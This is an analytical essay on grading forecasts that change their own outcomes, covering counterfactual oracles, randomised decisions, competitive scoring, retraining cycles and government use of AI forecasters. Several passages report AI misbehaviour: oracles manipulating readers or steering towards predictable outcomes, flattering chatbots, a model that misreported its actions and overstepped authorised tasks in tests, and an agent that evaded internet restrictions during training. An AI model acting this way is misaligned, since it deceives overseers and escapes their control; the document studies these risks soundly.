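Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this procedure for AI systems in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An "oracle" is an AI system that can only answer questions. It could still influence people through its answers, and if its designers rewarded it for accuracy, it could learn to give answers that make themselves come true. With a "counterfactual oracle", a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle shuts down without a reward before anyone reads the answer. The oracle therefore gets the most reward by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling answers because the reward no longer depends on what happens when people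 read the answer. The oracle could then safely give self-negating warnings, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want such warnings when they ask about future risks.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed profit. When people could read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error on them fell to zero. Its error on the published forecasts did not fall to zero, because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody read the forecast.

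A sealed forecast is not quite a baseline forecast, because the cabinet may still learn of the danger in some other way. Suppose an ally's warning makes it mobilise in half of all such crises. If attacks follow 80% of the time without mobilisation and 32% with it, they will follow 56% of sealed forecasts, and an honest forecaster will write 56%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same problem with oracles. If one oracle's answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then forecast a world in which people act on the second's answer. An online discussion, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, suggests that the problem could arise even if an oracle only suspects that others exist. It might use its answer to persuade readers to reward all oracles, expecting the others to do the same. A warning service doesn't need a system that calculating,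 but allied services and newspapers already cause the simpler problem of alerting the cabinet while a forecast is sealed.

In theory, any chance that a forecast will be hidden, however small, removes an oracle's incentive to manipulate. But a parliamentary committee needs actual hidden forecasts to score. If a country has three border crises a decade and hides the forecast in one crisis out of a hundred, the committee will score one forecast about every 330 years.

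### Choosing the response by lot

The cabinet could instead read every forecast and sometimes choose its response at random. Suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance of attack if the army stays in barracks and 32% if it mobilises. The cabinet then holds a lottery with a 90% chance of mobilising and a 10% chance of staying put. The lottery alone does not make honesty her best strategy. If she falsely gives an 85% chance of attack after mobilisation, the cabinet will reverse the lottery's odds, and her expected Brier score will improve from 0.21 to 0.19. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which misreporting benefits the forecaster even though the decision-maker chooses completely at random a third of the time.

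In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues remove the incentive by dividing each score by the chance that the lottery gave the chosen action. If an option had a one-in-ten chance, its score is multiplied by ten when the cabinet takes it. The forecaster's expected score is the sum of her scores for the two options, 0.16 + 0.22 = 0.38, whatever odds the cabinet uses, so she gains nothing by changing them. The false 85% worsens her expected score to 0.66. Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring method can make honesty about every option the only best strategy unless every option has some chance of being chosen.

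The lottery also works when the cabinet knows more than the forecaster. When an allied leader's telephone calls told the cabinet which crises were grave, the ordinary score rewarded misleading forecasts of 32% if troops mobilised and 10% if they stayed in barracks. If the cabinet draws lots in every crisis and a clerk records the odds, the weighted score rewards forecasts of 18% and 45%, which show the effect of mobilising.

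The drawback is an erratic score. Suppose the lottery keeps the army in barracks and no attack comes. The honest forecaster's Brier score of 0.64 is divided by the 0.1 chance of barracks and becomes 6.4. As the table shows, her score becomes more erratic as the cabinet gives barracks a smaller chance, although her expected score is 0.38 in every row.

| Chance the lottery gives barracks | Her score after a quiet fortnight in barracks | How often that happens | Crises needed before her average is typically within 0.1 of 0.38 |
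|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.28 | 1 crisis in 10 | 18 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 1 crisis in 50 | 77 |
| 1% | 64 | 1 crisis in 500 | 825 |

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) cites this variability, and the large worst-case losses for whoever pays the forecasters, as reasons to look for alternatives. The payment budget therefore limits how small an option's chance of being chosen can be. If the largest payment for a forecast is $1 before weighting and the government can afford $20, every option needs at least a 5% chance.

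The scorer also has to know how likely the cabinet was to act as it did. If the cabinet was merely unpredictable and did not choose by lottery, somebody would have to estimate that probability, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can do this without biasing the score.

Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would use their method. In their example, a project manager choosing between two software developers would sometimes have to hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". A cabinet that decided at random whether to defend its border would be even less credible. A later paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, considers asking a single expert to recommend an action instead. This requires no random choice, but the decision-maker gets a recommendation without accurate forecasts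 for each option.

### Withholding a warning when lives are at stake

Sealing warnings and drawing lots both deliberately leave a country undefended some of the time. Suppose a government had a hundred crises like this one and sealed the warnings in ten of them. If nobody else warned it, it would suffer about eight attacks in those ten crises instead of about three. The government would learn a good deal about whether the service was right. If the service was right about the danger, there is a 97% chance that at least six of the ten crises would end in an attack, compared with 6% if it had exaggerated and mobilising achieved nothing. But the government would have allowed about five attacks that it could have prevented.

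A defender of the test could say that distrust of a good service also leads to deaths, and that doctors withhold treatments in trials. But doctors do so when they don't know which treatment is better, and patients agree to take part. A cabinet that believes a warning is probably sound has no such doubt, and the people living near the border haven't agreed to the test. The case for sealing is strongest when the government has no reason to trust the service, but such a government loses little by ignoring its warnings. The objection therefore rules out sealing a credible warning of an invasion.

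Sealing only low-stakes forecasts, such as how a rival will vote at the United Nations, would harm nobody and provide many cases. But it would measure only skill at low-stakes forecasts, which may differ from skill at serious ones. The Canadian analysts, for instance, were more underconfident about the forecasts that mattered most to policy. If analysts know which subjects the government never seals, the scores give them no reason to be honest about those subjects. Oracles have the same problem. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an online post, describes the design as learning from randomly chosen cases, but the sample isn't random if it leaves out every dangerous case.

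A government could also ask two teams for independent forecasts, read one and seal the other. The cabinet would still have almost as much information, but its response to the forecast it reads would also affect the sealed forecast's score. If both teams say 80% and the cabinet mobilises, attacks follow 32% of the time, and both forecasts get the same poor score of 0.45. The sealed team could make all-in forecasts instead, and the scorer could grade those fairly because they influence nobody. The scores would measure how well the team predicts events, including its own government's conduct, but the committee could not learn from them whether the country had been in danger.

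Drawing lots is easier to defend when a service cannot help everyone at once. Suppose a cyber defence agency finds 2,000 organisations with a dangerous software flaw and can telephone only 500 of them on the first day. It could call the hospitals first and draw lots for the remaining calls. The agency would still make just as many calls, and it could later compare break-ins at the organisations drawn with those at the organisations not drawn. In military exercises, officials can play the same crisis with and without the warning, but the results only show how well the forecaster predicts colleagues playing the enemy.

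In the oracle design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, an AI system plans in an imagined world where nobody reads its answer, while real people can read every answer. No warnings are withheld, but there are then no real cases in which a forecast was hidden, so the forecasts can't be checked against such cases.

### Why divergence scoring needs two cases

Boeken and colleagues use divergence scoring, which subtracts the unpredictability of the outcome from the score. The cabinet can read every warning and respond as it likes. The method needs at least two comparable cases for every action, because one outcome is not enough to tell whether a miss came from a bad forecast or bad luck.

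With two cases, the formula reduces to multiplying the two misses. Suppose the forecaster says 32% before each of two mobilisations. An attack is a miss of +0.68 and a quiet fortnight is a miss of −0.32. Two attacks give a score of 0.46, two quiet fortnights give 0.10, and one of each gives −0.22. If the true chance is 32%, these scores average zero. If it is 80%, two attacks are much more common and the average is 0.23, which is the square of the 48-point error. Misses in the same direction raise the score because they suggest a bad forecast, while misses in opposite directions lower it because they suggest luck. The formula can't score a single mobilisation, because there is no second miss to multiply by and its general form divides by zero.

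The same holds for each action separately. If the cabinet mobilises the army nine times and leaves it in barracks once, the scorer can grade the forecast for mobilising but not the one for staying in barracks. The record would then omit the only crisis that showed what happened without mobilisation.

After two mobilisations, an accurate 32% forecast still typically scores about 0.22 above or below zero, while a 20-point error adds only 0.04 on average. After twenty mobilisations, the typical deviation falls to about 0.016, small enough for a 20-point error to show. In simulations, Boeken and colleagues found that simpler estimates of the error that omit the correction were biased in small samples.

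The method suits routine warnings, such as the hundreds of similar notices the cyber agency might send each year. Unlike a lottery, it does not remove the effect of what the cabinet knows. It compares forecasts with observed frequencies, so in the telephone-call example it would reward the misleading forecasts of 32% and 10%.

### Setting forecasters against each other

A government without many comparable cases can compare forecasters on the same case. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson has two or more forecasters predict the result of every option. The government chooses an option, and each forecaster receives her own score minus the average of her rivals' scores. In the earlier example, a forecaster understated the chance that mediation would succeed because sanctions were easier to predict. If she has an equally well-informed rival, sanctions are easier for both of them to predict, so their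 scores cancel and she gains nothing by steering the government towards sanctions.

The government also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts, and under the main rule in Hudson's paper it believes the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster says 20% for mediation and her rival gives the true 50%, the government believes the rival and chooses mediation, and the liar scores 0.09 worse. If both say 20%, either can win by switching to the truth. Exaggerating the chance for sanctions also fails, because the government would impose them and the honest rival would win. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report, the government takes its best option and everyone is honest about that option. He also proves that, among scoring methods that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition can achieve this result.

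Believing the most favourable forecast is a dangerous rule for warnings. If one service says an attack is 80% likely if the army stays in barracks and another says 10%, the rule requires the cabinet to believe the second and keep the army at home. In the theory this never happens, because a rival who knew the truth would not say 10%, but real services often disagree sincerely. Hudson accepts that a government may refuse to ignore one of two forecasts, and shows that averaging them also works. With more than two forecasters, the government can keep the incentive by occasionally leaving one of them out of the average at random.

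All these proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If they don't, a forecaster can gain by steering the government towards the subject she knows better than her rival. Suppose both know that mediation has a 50% chance of success, but the rival wrongly believes that sanctions have a 45% chance instead of 25%. If she is honest, the government chooses mediation and they tie. If she says 15% for mediation, the average forecasts become 32.5% for mediation and 35% for sanctions, so the government imposes sanctions and she beats her rival by 0.04. Intelligence agencies are especially likely to have unequal information, since one may have satellites and another may have agents.

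Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with unequal information to future research, though his experiments offer some encouragement. He trained small models to predict eight possible outcomes of eight possible actions for a simulated user. Models trained on an ordinary score steered the user towards actions that were easy to predict. They became less accurate across all the actions, and the user's results soon stopped improving. When models were trained in competition, both their accuracy and the user's results kept improving. In one version, the rivals were two predictions from the same model with different parts of its network switched off at random, a much milder disagreement than one between two agencies.

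Competition could also help with the problem of too many options. Ten yes-or-no measures, for example, can be combined in 1,024 ways. Hudson shows that the government can ask forecasters to compare one half of the combinations with the other, keep the better half and repeat. Ten rounds are enough to leave a single combination, and forecasters still have an incentive to be honest.

Two services that disagree only about what would happen if the army stayed in barracks get the same score as long as the cabinet mobilises, however wrong one of them is. Hudson notes one limit on such errors, which is that when a rival's forecast for an untaken option is wrong enough, a forecaster can gain by praising that option until the government tries it. In the border crisis, that would mean persuading the cabinet to leave the army in barracks to expose a rival's mistake.

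Competitive scoring could encourage honesty in a one-off crisis without withholding forecasts, because it needs only one outcome and the forecasters know the rule beforehand. But one outcome is a poor basis for choosing between forecasters. Suppose the chance of an attack after mobilising is 32%, and one service forecasts 32% while its rival forecasts 5%. The first service would win easily over many crises, but in a single crisis there is a 68% chance that the fortnight passes without an attack and the rival wins.

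## What happens when AI advisers are trained or chosen on outcomes their advice has changed?

Governments have begun to use AI systems for some of the work done by the intelligence services in the earlier examples. The best-documented use is forecasting conflict. Hindustan Times' *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that the EU's diplomatic service and the UN Development Programme have adopted VIEWS, a model from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The Dutch foreign ministry and some UN agencies use CAST, which forecasts political violence up to six months ahead. The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is building a "prediction hub" for the defence ministry that will use images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras. RAND, an American think-tank, finished a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting in February 2026. When The Economist asked about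 Iran, the system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. It produced this forecast without classified intelligence or the usual checks for government clients.

American intelligence agencies also use language models, though mostly for routine work as far as outsiders can tell. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* describes Osiris, a CIA system that summarises public information for all 18 agencies, and ChatDIA, which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs on a top-secret network. The CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" for drafting and editing, and its deputy director has said they will not do the analysts' thinking. Mantic, a British forecasting start-up, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence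 Agencies* found that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret. Outsiders therefore don't know how often officials act on a machine's forecasts, which they would need to know to interpret its record.

### How well AI forecasters do on public questions

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast the price of Brent crude oil, whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and other outcomes. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest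 looked only four months ahead.

In spring 2026 Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero means the teams were equally accurate, and the margin of error included zero. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

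Several AI systems have probably also caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a continuing test called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same caveat. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, raises a different doubt. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price with the question. By 11 August the test had scored 527 forecasters, of whom 442 had done worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it.

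The best systems and the best people are now close on public questions that resolve within a few months, and these disputes are about which is slightly ahead.

### Why these scores may not carry over to advice

Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The bots' forecasts have almost no influence on such outcomes, so the scores are a fair measure of their all-in forecasts. The scores are much weaker evidence about warnings to a cabinet, which can change the outcome by calling up an army.

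Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a famous betting price can help cause or prevent the event people are betting on by changing what donors, journalists and party officials do. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the odds on Polymarket that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day. Nechepurenko claims only that the market became part of what Biden's party was reacting to, not that it caused the party's panic. He also cites earlier research that found such effects mixed and often overstated. AI systems are now part of these markets. Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times that his firm's forecasts were probably already having a small impact, because customers use them in trading decisions.

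Advice also requires conditional forecasts, which the contests mostly leave out. A minister choosing between mobilising and waiting needs a forecast for each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, and expected gradual improvement. The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which nobody can do with a border crisis. An AI system that forecasts well in the game might still misjudge a real neighbouring country, because the game has fixed rules that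 the system can learn.

Forecasting habits that improve a public score can also be wrong for warnings. Metaculus instructs the bots it builds to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most questions, but a cabinet that heeds a warning of attack is trying to preserve the status quo. If it succeeds, a bot that leaned towards "no attack" scores better than one that gave an attack a higher probability.

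Developers can give a bot only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, then change its instructions and repeat the test as often as they like, which they can't do with a human forecaster. The bot's forecast cannot alter the past event, but other people's warnings and the responses to them may have. A bot tested on the Ebola reports of September 2014 would score well by forecasting about 8,000 cases in Liberia by late December and badly by forecasting the CDC's 226,000. A developer who kept whichever version did best on many such tests would end up with a good all-in forecaster for a world where other people had already given the warnings. If a government then relied on that bot instead of those people, its forecasts would be based on precautions that nobody had been given a reason to take.

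### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Developers also train language models directly on results. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a forecast and receives a reward based on what happened, and the training program adjusts the model to earn higher rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the Brier score as the reward and proves that, under its assumptions, a model that earns the highest reward is also the best possible forecaster. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120b on news events 7 to 90 days ahead, using five scoring rules as rewards. Most trained versions improved. The one trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated.

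Training on outcomes has weaknesses even when forecasts don't affect those outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports improvements of 5 to 10% in the Brier score, but also notes that long training can push a model towards forecasts near 0% or 100%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that judging a forecast by a single outcome can reward luck.

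The two training experiments used questions that had already resolved, so the forecasts could not affect the outcomes. An adviser in regular use would eventually need training on newer events, including the ones it had warned about. Suppose a model has learned from border crises in which nobody acted, and forecasts an 80% chance of attack. The cabinet mobilises whenever the forecast is above 50%, and the attack rate falls to 32%. After the developer retrains it on these crises, the model forecasts 32%. The cabinet therefore does not mobilise, and the attack rate returns to 80%.

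The table shows two developers over six periods, each with the same large number of crises. One developer retrains the model on only the latest period. The other retrains it on every period so far, including an original one in which nobody acted and 80% of crises ended in an attack.

| Period | Forecast, trained on the latest period | Attacks that follow | Forecast, trained on all periods | Attacks that follow |
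|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 80% | 32% |
| 2 | 32% | 80% | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 80% | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| 4 | 32% | 80% | 56% | 32% |
| 5 | 80% | 32% | 51% | 32% |
| 6 | 32% | 80% | 48% | 80% |

The first developer's model is wrong in every period. Its average Brier score is 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and attacks follow 56% of crises. The second developer's model settles close to 50%, because the cabinet changes its mind at that forecast. The cabinet then mobilises in about five periods out of eight, and attacks follow half of all crises. The 50% forecast looks well calibrated over the years, but the true risk of attack is never 50%. A cabinet that ignored the model and always mobilised would have suffered attacks in only 32% of crises.

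The developer could avoid the cycle by recording whether the army mobilised and training the model to forecast each case separately. The model would then learn both the 80% and the 32% figures. Like any conditional forecast, these would be misleading if the cabinet knew things about the danger that the model didn't.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, starts from a 2020 study of this cycle by Perdomo and three co-authors. They called a model stable if retraining it on the outcomes that follow its predictions leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the outcomes respond weakly and smoothly enough to the predictions. When the model forecasts a single probability and is scored with the Brier score, the condition is that changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the rate of attacks by less than one point.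 The milder crisis, in which the cabinet's effort grew with its alarm, meets this condition, so retraining would settle at the correct all-in forecast of 28.6%. The cabinet with a 50% threshold does not meet it, because moving the forecast from 50% to 50.1% lowers the rate of attacks by 48 points.

A stable model can also be accurate only because its forecasts changed the outcomes. In the experiment by Armstrong and O'Rorke, a company's profit depended partly on the published forecast. If a developer retrained a model on the profits that followed its forecasts, its forecast for a company that would have earned 6 without one would rise to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5. At 10.5 the forecast matches the profit, and nobody could tell from the data that the forecast had raised it.

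Researchers have since asked what a developer should aim for if not stability. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes performative risk, a model's error once people have reacted to it. A stable model makes the smallest errors under the conditions it has created, but another model might make smaller errors under the conditions it would create. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for an equilibrium and argues that institutions should keep adjusting how they use their models. That objection is persuasive for warnings, because stability and performative risk both concern the model's errors, while a cabinet cares more about how many attacks there are.

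The cycle in the table follows by arithmetic once the cabinet's rule is fixed, and the convergence result is a theorem. The nearest real examples come from hospitals, such as the pneumonia model trained on data from patients whom doctors had already treated differently. No published experiment seems to have put a language model through the cycle with officials acting on its forecasts.

Language models could also pick up the mistake without any scores, because the text they are trained on includes newspapers. After a successful warning, many articles may call it a false alarm, and a model that took them at face value would learn to discount the next warning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit this kind of error. The training data would record most text as a claim that somebody made, such as "this newspaper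 wrote that the warning was a false alarm", and the model would estimate separately whether the claim was true. The paper sets out what this labelling must achieve but does not provide a finished method.

### Can training teach a model to steer?

A model in the retraining cycle misjudges the danger because its data are misleading. More worryingly, training on accuracy could teach it to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Hudson warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that such steering could have bad effects on inflation, crime and health care, and gives the extreme example that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

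This could happen even if the model has no goals. Suppose a developer sells two versions of a model to governments that must choose between mediation and sanctions. By chance, one version slightly understates what mediation can achieve. Its clients impose sanctions more often, sanctions usually fail, and its forecasts of failure score well. The developer keeps that version because it has the better record. This is Othman and Sandholm's example of profitable misreporting, except that nobody has lied. Bengio and colleagues warn that choosing between saved versions of a model by their errors after release creates pressure to steer the world, even if every other part of the training is harmless.

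Oesterheld and colleagues' proof gives this solid theoretical support, but the experimental evidence is much weaker. Hudson's small models learned to steer a user towards actions with predictable results, but they were not language models and the user was simulated.

The closest evidence from language models comes from chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers, a common practice. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that these chatbots tend to flatter users and confirm mistaken beliefs, so rewarding an answer for its effect on the reader can distort it. The published experiments on training models to forecast don't test whether rewarding forecasts for coming true would do the same, because those forecasts had no readers who could make them come true.

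*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a way to test whether a model chooses futures that are easy to forecast. Researchers would tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it something complicated about their own future, such as which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would repeat the question after telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicted simpler experiments in the first case, it might be choosing an easy future, but a sensible adviser could also recommend a simple experiment for good reasons. Nobody appears to have published results from this test.

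One way to remove the incentive is to avoid rewarding outcomes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) found that outcomes did not reveal mistakes in how forecasting systems had worked. It instead rewards a model for how it makes a forecast, using five criteria that ignore whether the forecast came true. Bengio and colleagues go further, proposing a model that would train on a fixed set of data, with no reward or choice between versions depending on what happened after release. Later events could enter the data for a future model, but only as observations to explain.

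They prove that the chance of such training producing a dangerous model is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous models among all possible models with about the same training error, and the largest factor by which training could raise that share. They argue that both numbers are small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors that the training would not reward. But they have not measured either number, and the guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or misuse by people.

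Their design still has to include a rule for what to publish when a forecast affects its own outcome. If several forecasts would come true, a separate program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. If none would, the program may publish the one that comes closest. This last rule can go wrong in the border crisis. If the cabinet mobilises only when the forecast is above 50%, and mobilisation stops six attacks in ten, a forecast just above 50% lowers the rate to 32% and misses by about 18 points. A forecast of 50% leaves the rate at 80% and misses by 30 points. The program would therefore publish the higher forecast, and the cabinet would mobilise.

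If mobilisation instead stopped nine attacks in ten, attacks would follow a forecast just above 50% in 8% of cases, a miss of 42 points. The program would then publish 50%, and the army would stay in barracks. This rule scores a warning worse when the response it triggers is more effective. The design's safety check blocks an answer if publishing it would make serious harm much more likely than giving no answer. The check might not catch this case, because the cabinet would also not mobilise without a forecast. The design does let the government ask for the chance of attack under each option, which would avoid the problem.

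### How buyers can choose the wrong adviser

Even if every developer trained its models carefully, a government could still buy the wrong model. There seems to be no published study of how governments choose between competing AI advisers, so the argument below rests on arithmetic.

Suppose a ministry tests two systems for several years before any official reads their forecasts. One forecasts an 80% chance of attack in every border crisis and the other 32%. Attacks follow 80% of the time, so the first system wins the contract with a Brier score of 0.16 against 0.39. The cabinet now reads the winning system's forecasts and mobilises, attacks fall to 32%, and the system's score worsens to 0.45. The losing system, still running but unread, now scores 0.22, so the ministry switches to it when the contract comes up for renewal. The cabinet reads its 32% forecasts and does not mobilise, attacks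 return to 80%, and the scores reverse again. The ministry ends up in the retraining cycle even though neither system has been retrained.

The evidence against the heeded system would look convincing. After ten mobilisations, its average score would be better than that of a system that always said 50% only if attacks had followed at least seven of them, and the chance of that is less than 2%.

Comparing scores across countries has the same flaw. If a company sold identical warnings to Canada and the United States, its record would probably look better in Canada, where the government can do less to change events, and best in a country that ignored the warnings. The company would have a reason to advertise the Canadian record, and a buyer might conclude that its system was more accurate than a rival that had advised only the United States.

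Buyers may also prefer a system that seldom warns because warnings are expensive to act on. But a minister who overlooked a danger will blame the system for not mentioning it, and a company that fears losing its contract after one missed attack has a reason to exaggerate threats. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how recently the country was surprised, as it does for intelligence services that alternate between too many alerts and too few.

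Cheap forecasts could make it harder to choose between advisers. Hindustan Times reports that superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week over a question, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If ministries ask for forecasts before far more decisions, and act on them, there will be fewer cases in which a danger ran its course without a response. Buyers need those cases to compare advisers fairly.

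The guarantee that Bengio and colleagues offer does not cover this problem. Their training method requires that no one select future models by the outcomes of using earlier ones. A ministry that renews contracts based on accuracy makes that kind of selection, and the developer cannot prevent it.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

AI companies face a version of the same difficulty when they test their own products. On 28 September 2026 news broke that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety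 systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The test results were a warning to OpenAI's managers. They included a baseline forecast that the model would be too likely to overstep its instructions and misreport its actions if the public used it. OpenAI then kept the model from the public. If no such harm occurs this autumn, that will not show whether the tests were right or exaggerated the danger, because the people who might have been harmed never had the model. An investor who thinks the delay wasted money and a safety researcher who thinks it prevented a disaster can both cite the absence of harm as support.

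On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI says the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and trouble with another model would not settle whether the shelved version of Astra was safe. A safe release of a corrected version would not settle it either, since the corrections might be the reason it was safe.

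Part of the warning can still be checked. The claim that the model exceeded its permissions in tests is about the past, like the intelligence service's report that the neighbour had moved bridging equipment to the border. No decision about the release can make that claim false, and anyone with access to the model and the tests could try to repeat the result. Whether the behaviour seen in tests would lead to harm in public use is uncertain.

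OpenAI could study that step by comparing test results with later incidents for the models it releases, but most of those models passed the tests. Incidents among them would show how often the tests miss a dangerous model. Nobody could count how many of the models that failed would have been harmless, because those models would not be released. A company that judged its testers by this record would count the dangers they missed but not the disasters they prevented.

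## What can a government check when outcomes cannot grade AI advice?

Once a government acts on an AI system's warning, the outcome is weak evidence of whether the warning was right. The government can still check whether the system's forecasts are consistent with one another, whether it was right about things that had already happened, how well it forecasts events the government cannot affect, and whether reviewers find its reasoning sound.

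### Do the forecasts fit together?

People usually ask an AI system one question at a time, so its answers can contradict each other. If a system gives a 50% chance of an attack by 1 June and a 40% chance of one by 1 July, at least one estimate must be wrong, and a ministry can see that the same day. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) turns ten rules of this kind into automatic tests. One test checks that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. Another checks that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. The paper measures each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the system at its own odds.

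Among 2024 language models, those that broke fewer rules generally had better Brier scores. The multiplication test was the best guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. The adding-up test was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that failed it more often were, if anything, more accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so part of the link only reflects general ability.

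Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for the probabilities that a share's next-day return would fall in various ranges. A gambler exploiting the contradictions in their answers could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model and 20 cents against the least consistent. The more consistent models again tended to be more accurate, though the study covered only share returns.

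Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks to the questions they asked one model. Most of the remarks made its forecasts less consistent, including one that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. A ministry could test a warning the same way, by asking for the chance of an attack and then asking again with a remark that the minister is nervous. It would have to ask the questions separately. When the model was given all 14 share-return questions at once, its inconsistency almost vanished, probably because it could make the numbers add up.

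Consistent answers can still be wrong. A system that answers 50% to everything passes most of the ten tests, including the adding-up test, and a system certain that every share will rise by 150% tomorrow never contradicts itself. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repairing the forecasts of a system built on GPT-5.1. Using a language model without special training to repair them removed every inconsistency measured but made the Brier score about 4% worse. The paper's own method improved the Brier score by 9% and removed most of the inconsistency. But that method learned partly from how earlier questions had turned out, and a government that acts on the system's warnings changes the outcomes the method would need to learn from.

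In the border crisis, a ministry could compare the all-in forecast with the forecasts for each option. Suppose the system gives an 80% chance of attack if the army stays in barracks, 32% if it mobilises, and a 75% chance that the cabinet will mobilise. If the cabinet has no private information about the danger, the all-in forecast should be 0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 80 = 44%, so a forecast of 60% would be inconsistent. But this check cannot detect false forecasts that are consistent with each other. The false forecast of "80% in barracks, 85% mobilised", which kept the army at home and earned a better score, would pass if the system still gave a 75% chance of mobilisation and an all-in forecast of about 84%.

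### Facts that the response cannot change

A scorer can grade claims about where the neighbour's tanks were and how much fuel it had stored before the government mobilised, even if no attack comes, because mobilising cannot change those facts.

Facts from before the warning can provide much better evidence than a quiet fortnight after a mobilisation. Suppose that nine in ten neighbours planning to attack send blood supplies to their field hospitals beforehand, compared with three in ten only holding an exercise. A service that puts the danger at 80% should expect to find blood supplies 78% of the time, and a service that puts it at 10% should expect to find them 36% of the time. If photographs later show that the blood was there before the warning, this favours the 80% service by about 2.2 to 1. If it was not, this favours the 10% service by about 2.9 to 1. The quiet fortnight favoured the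 10% service by only 1.08 to 1.

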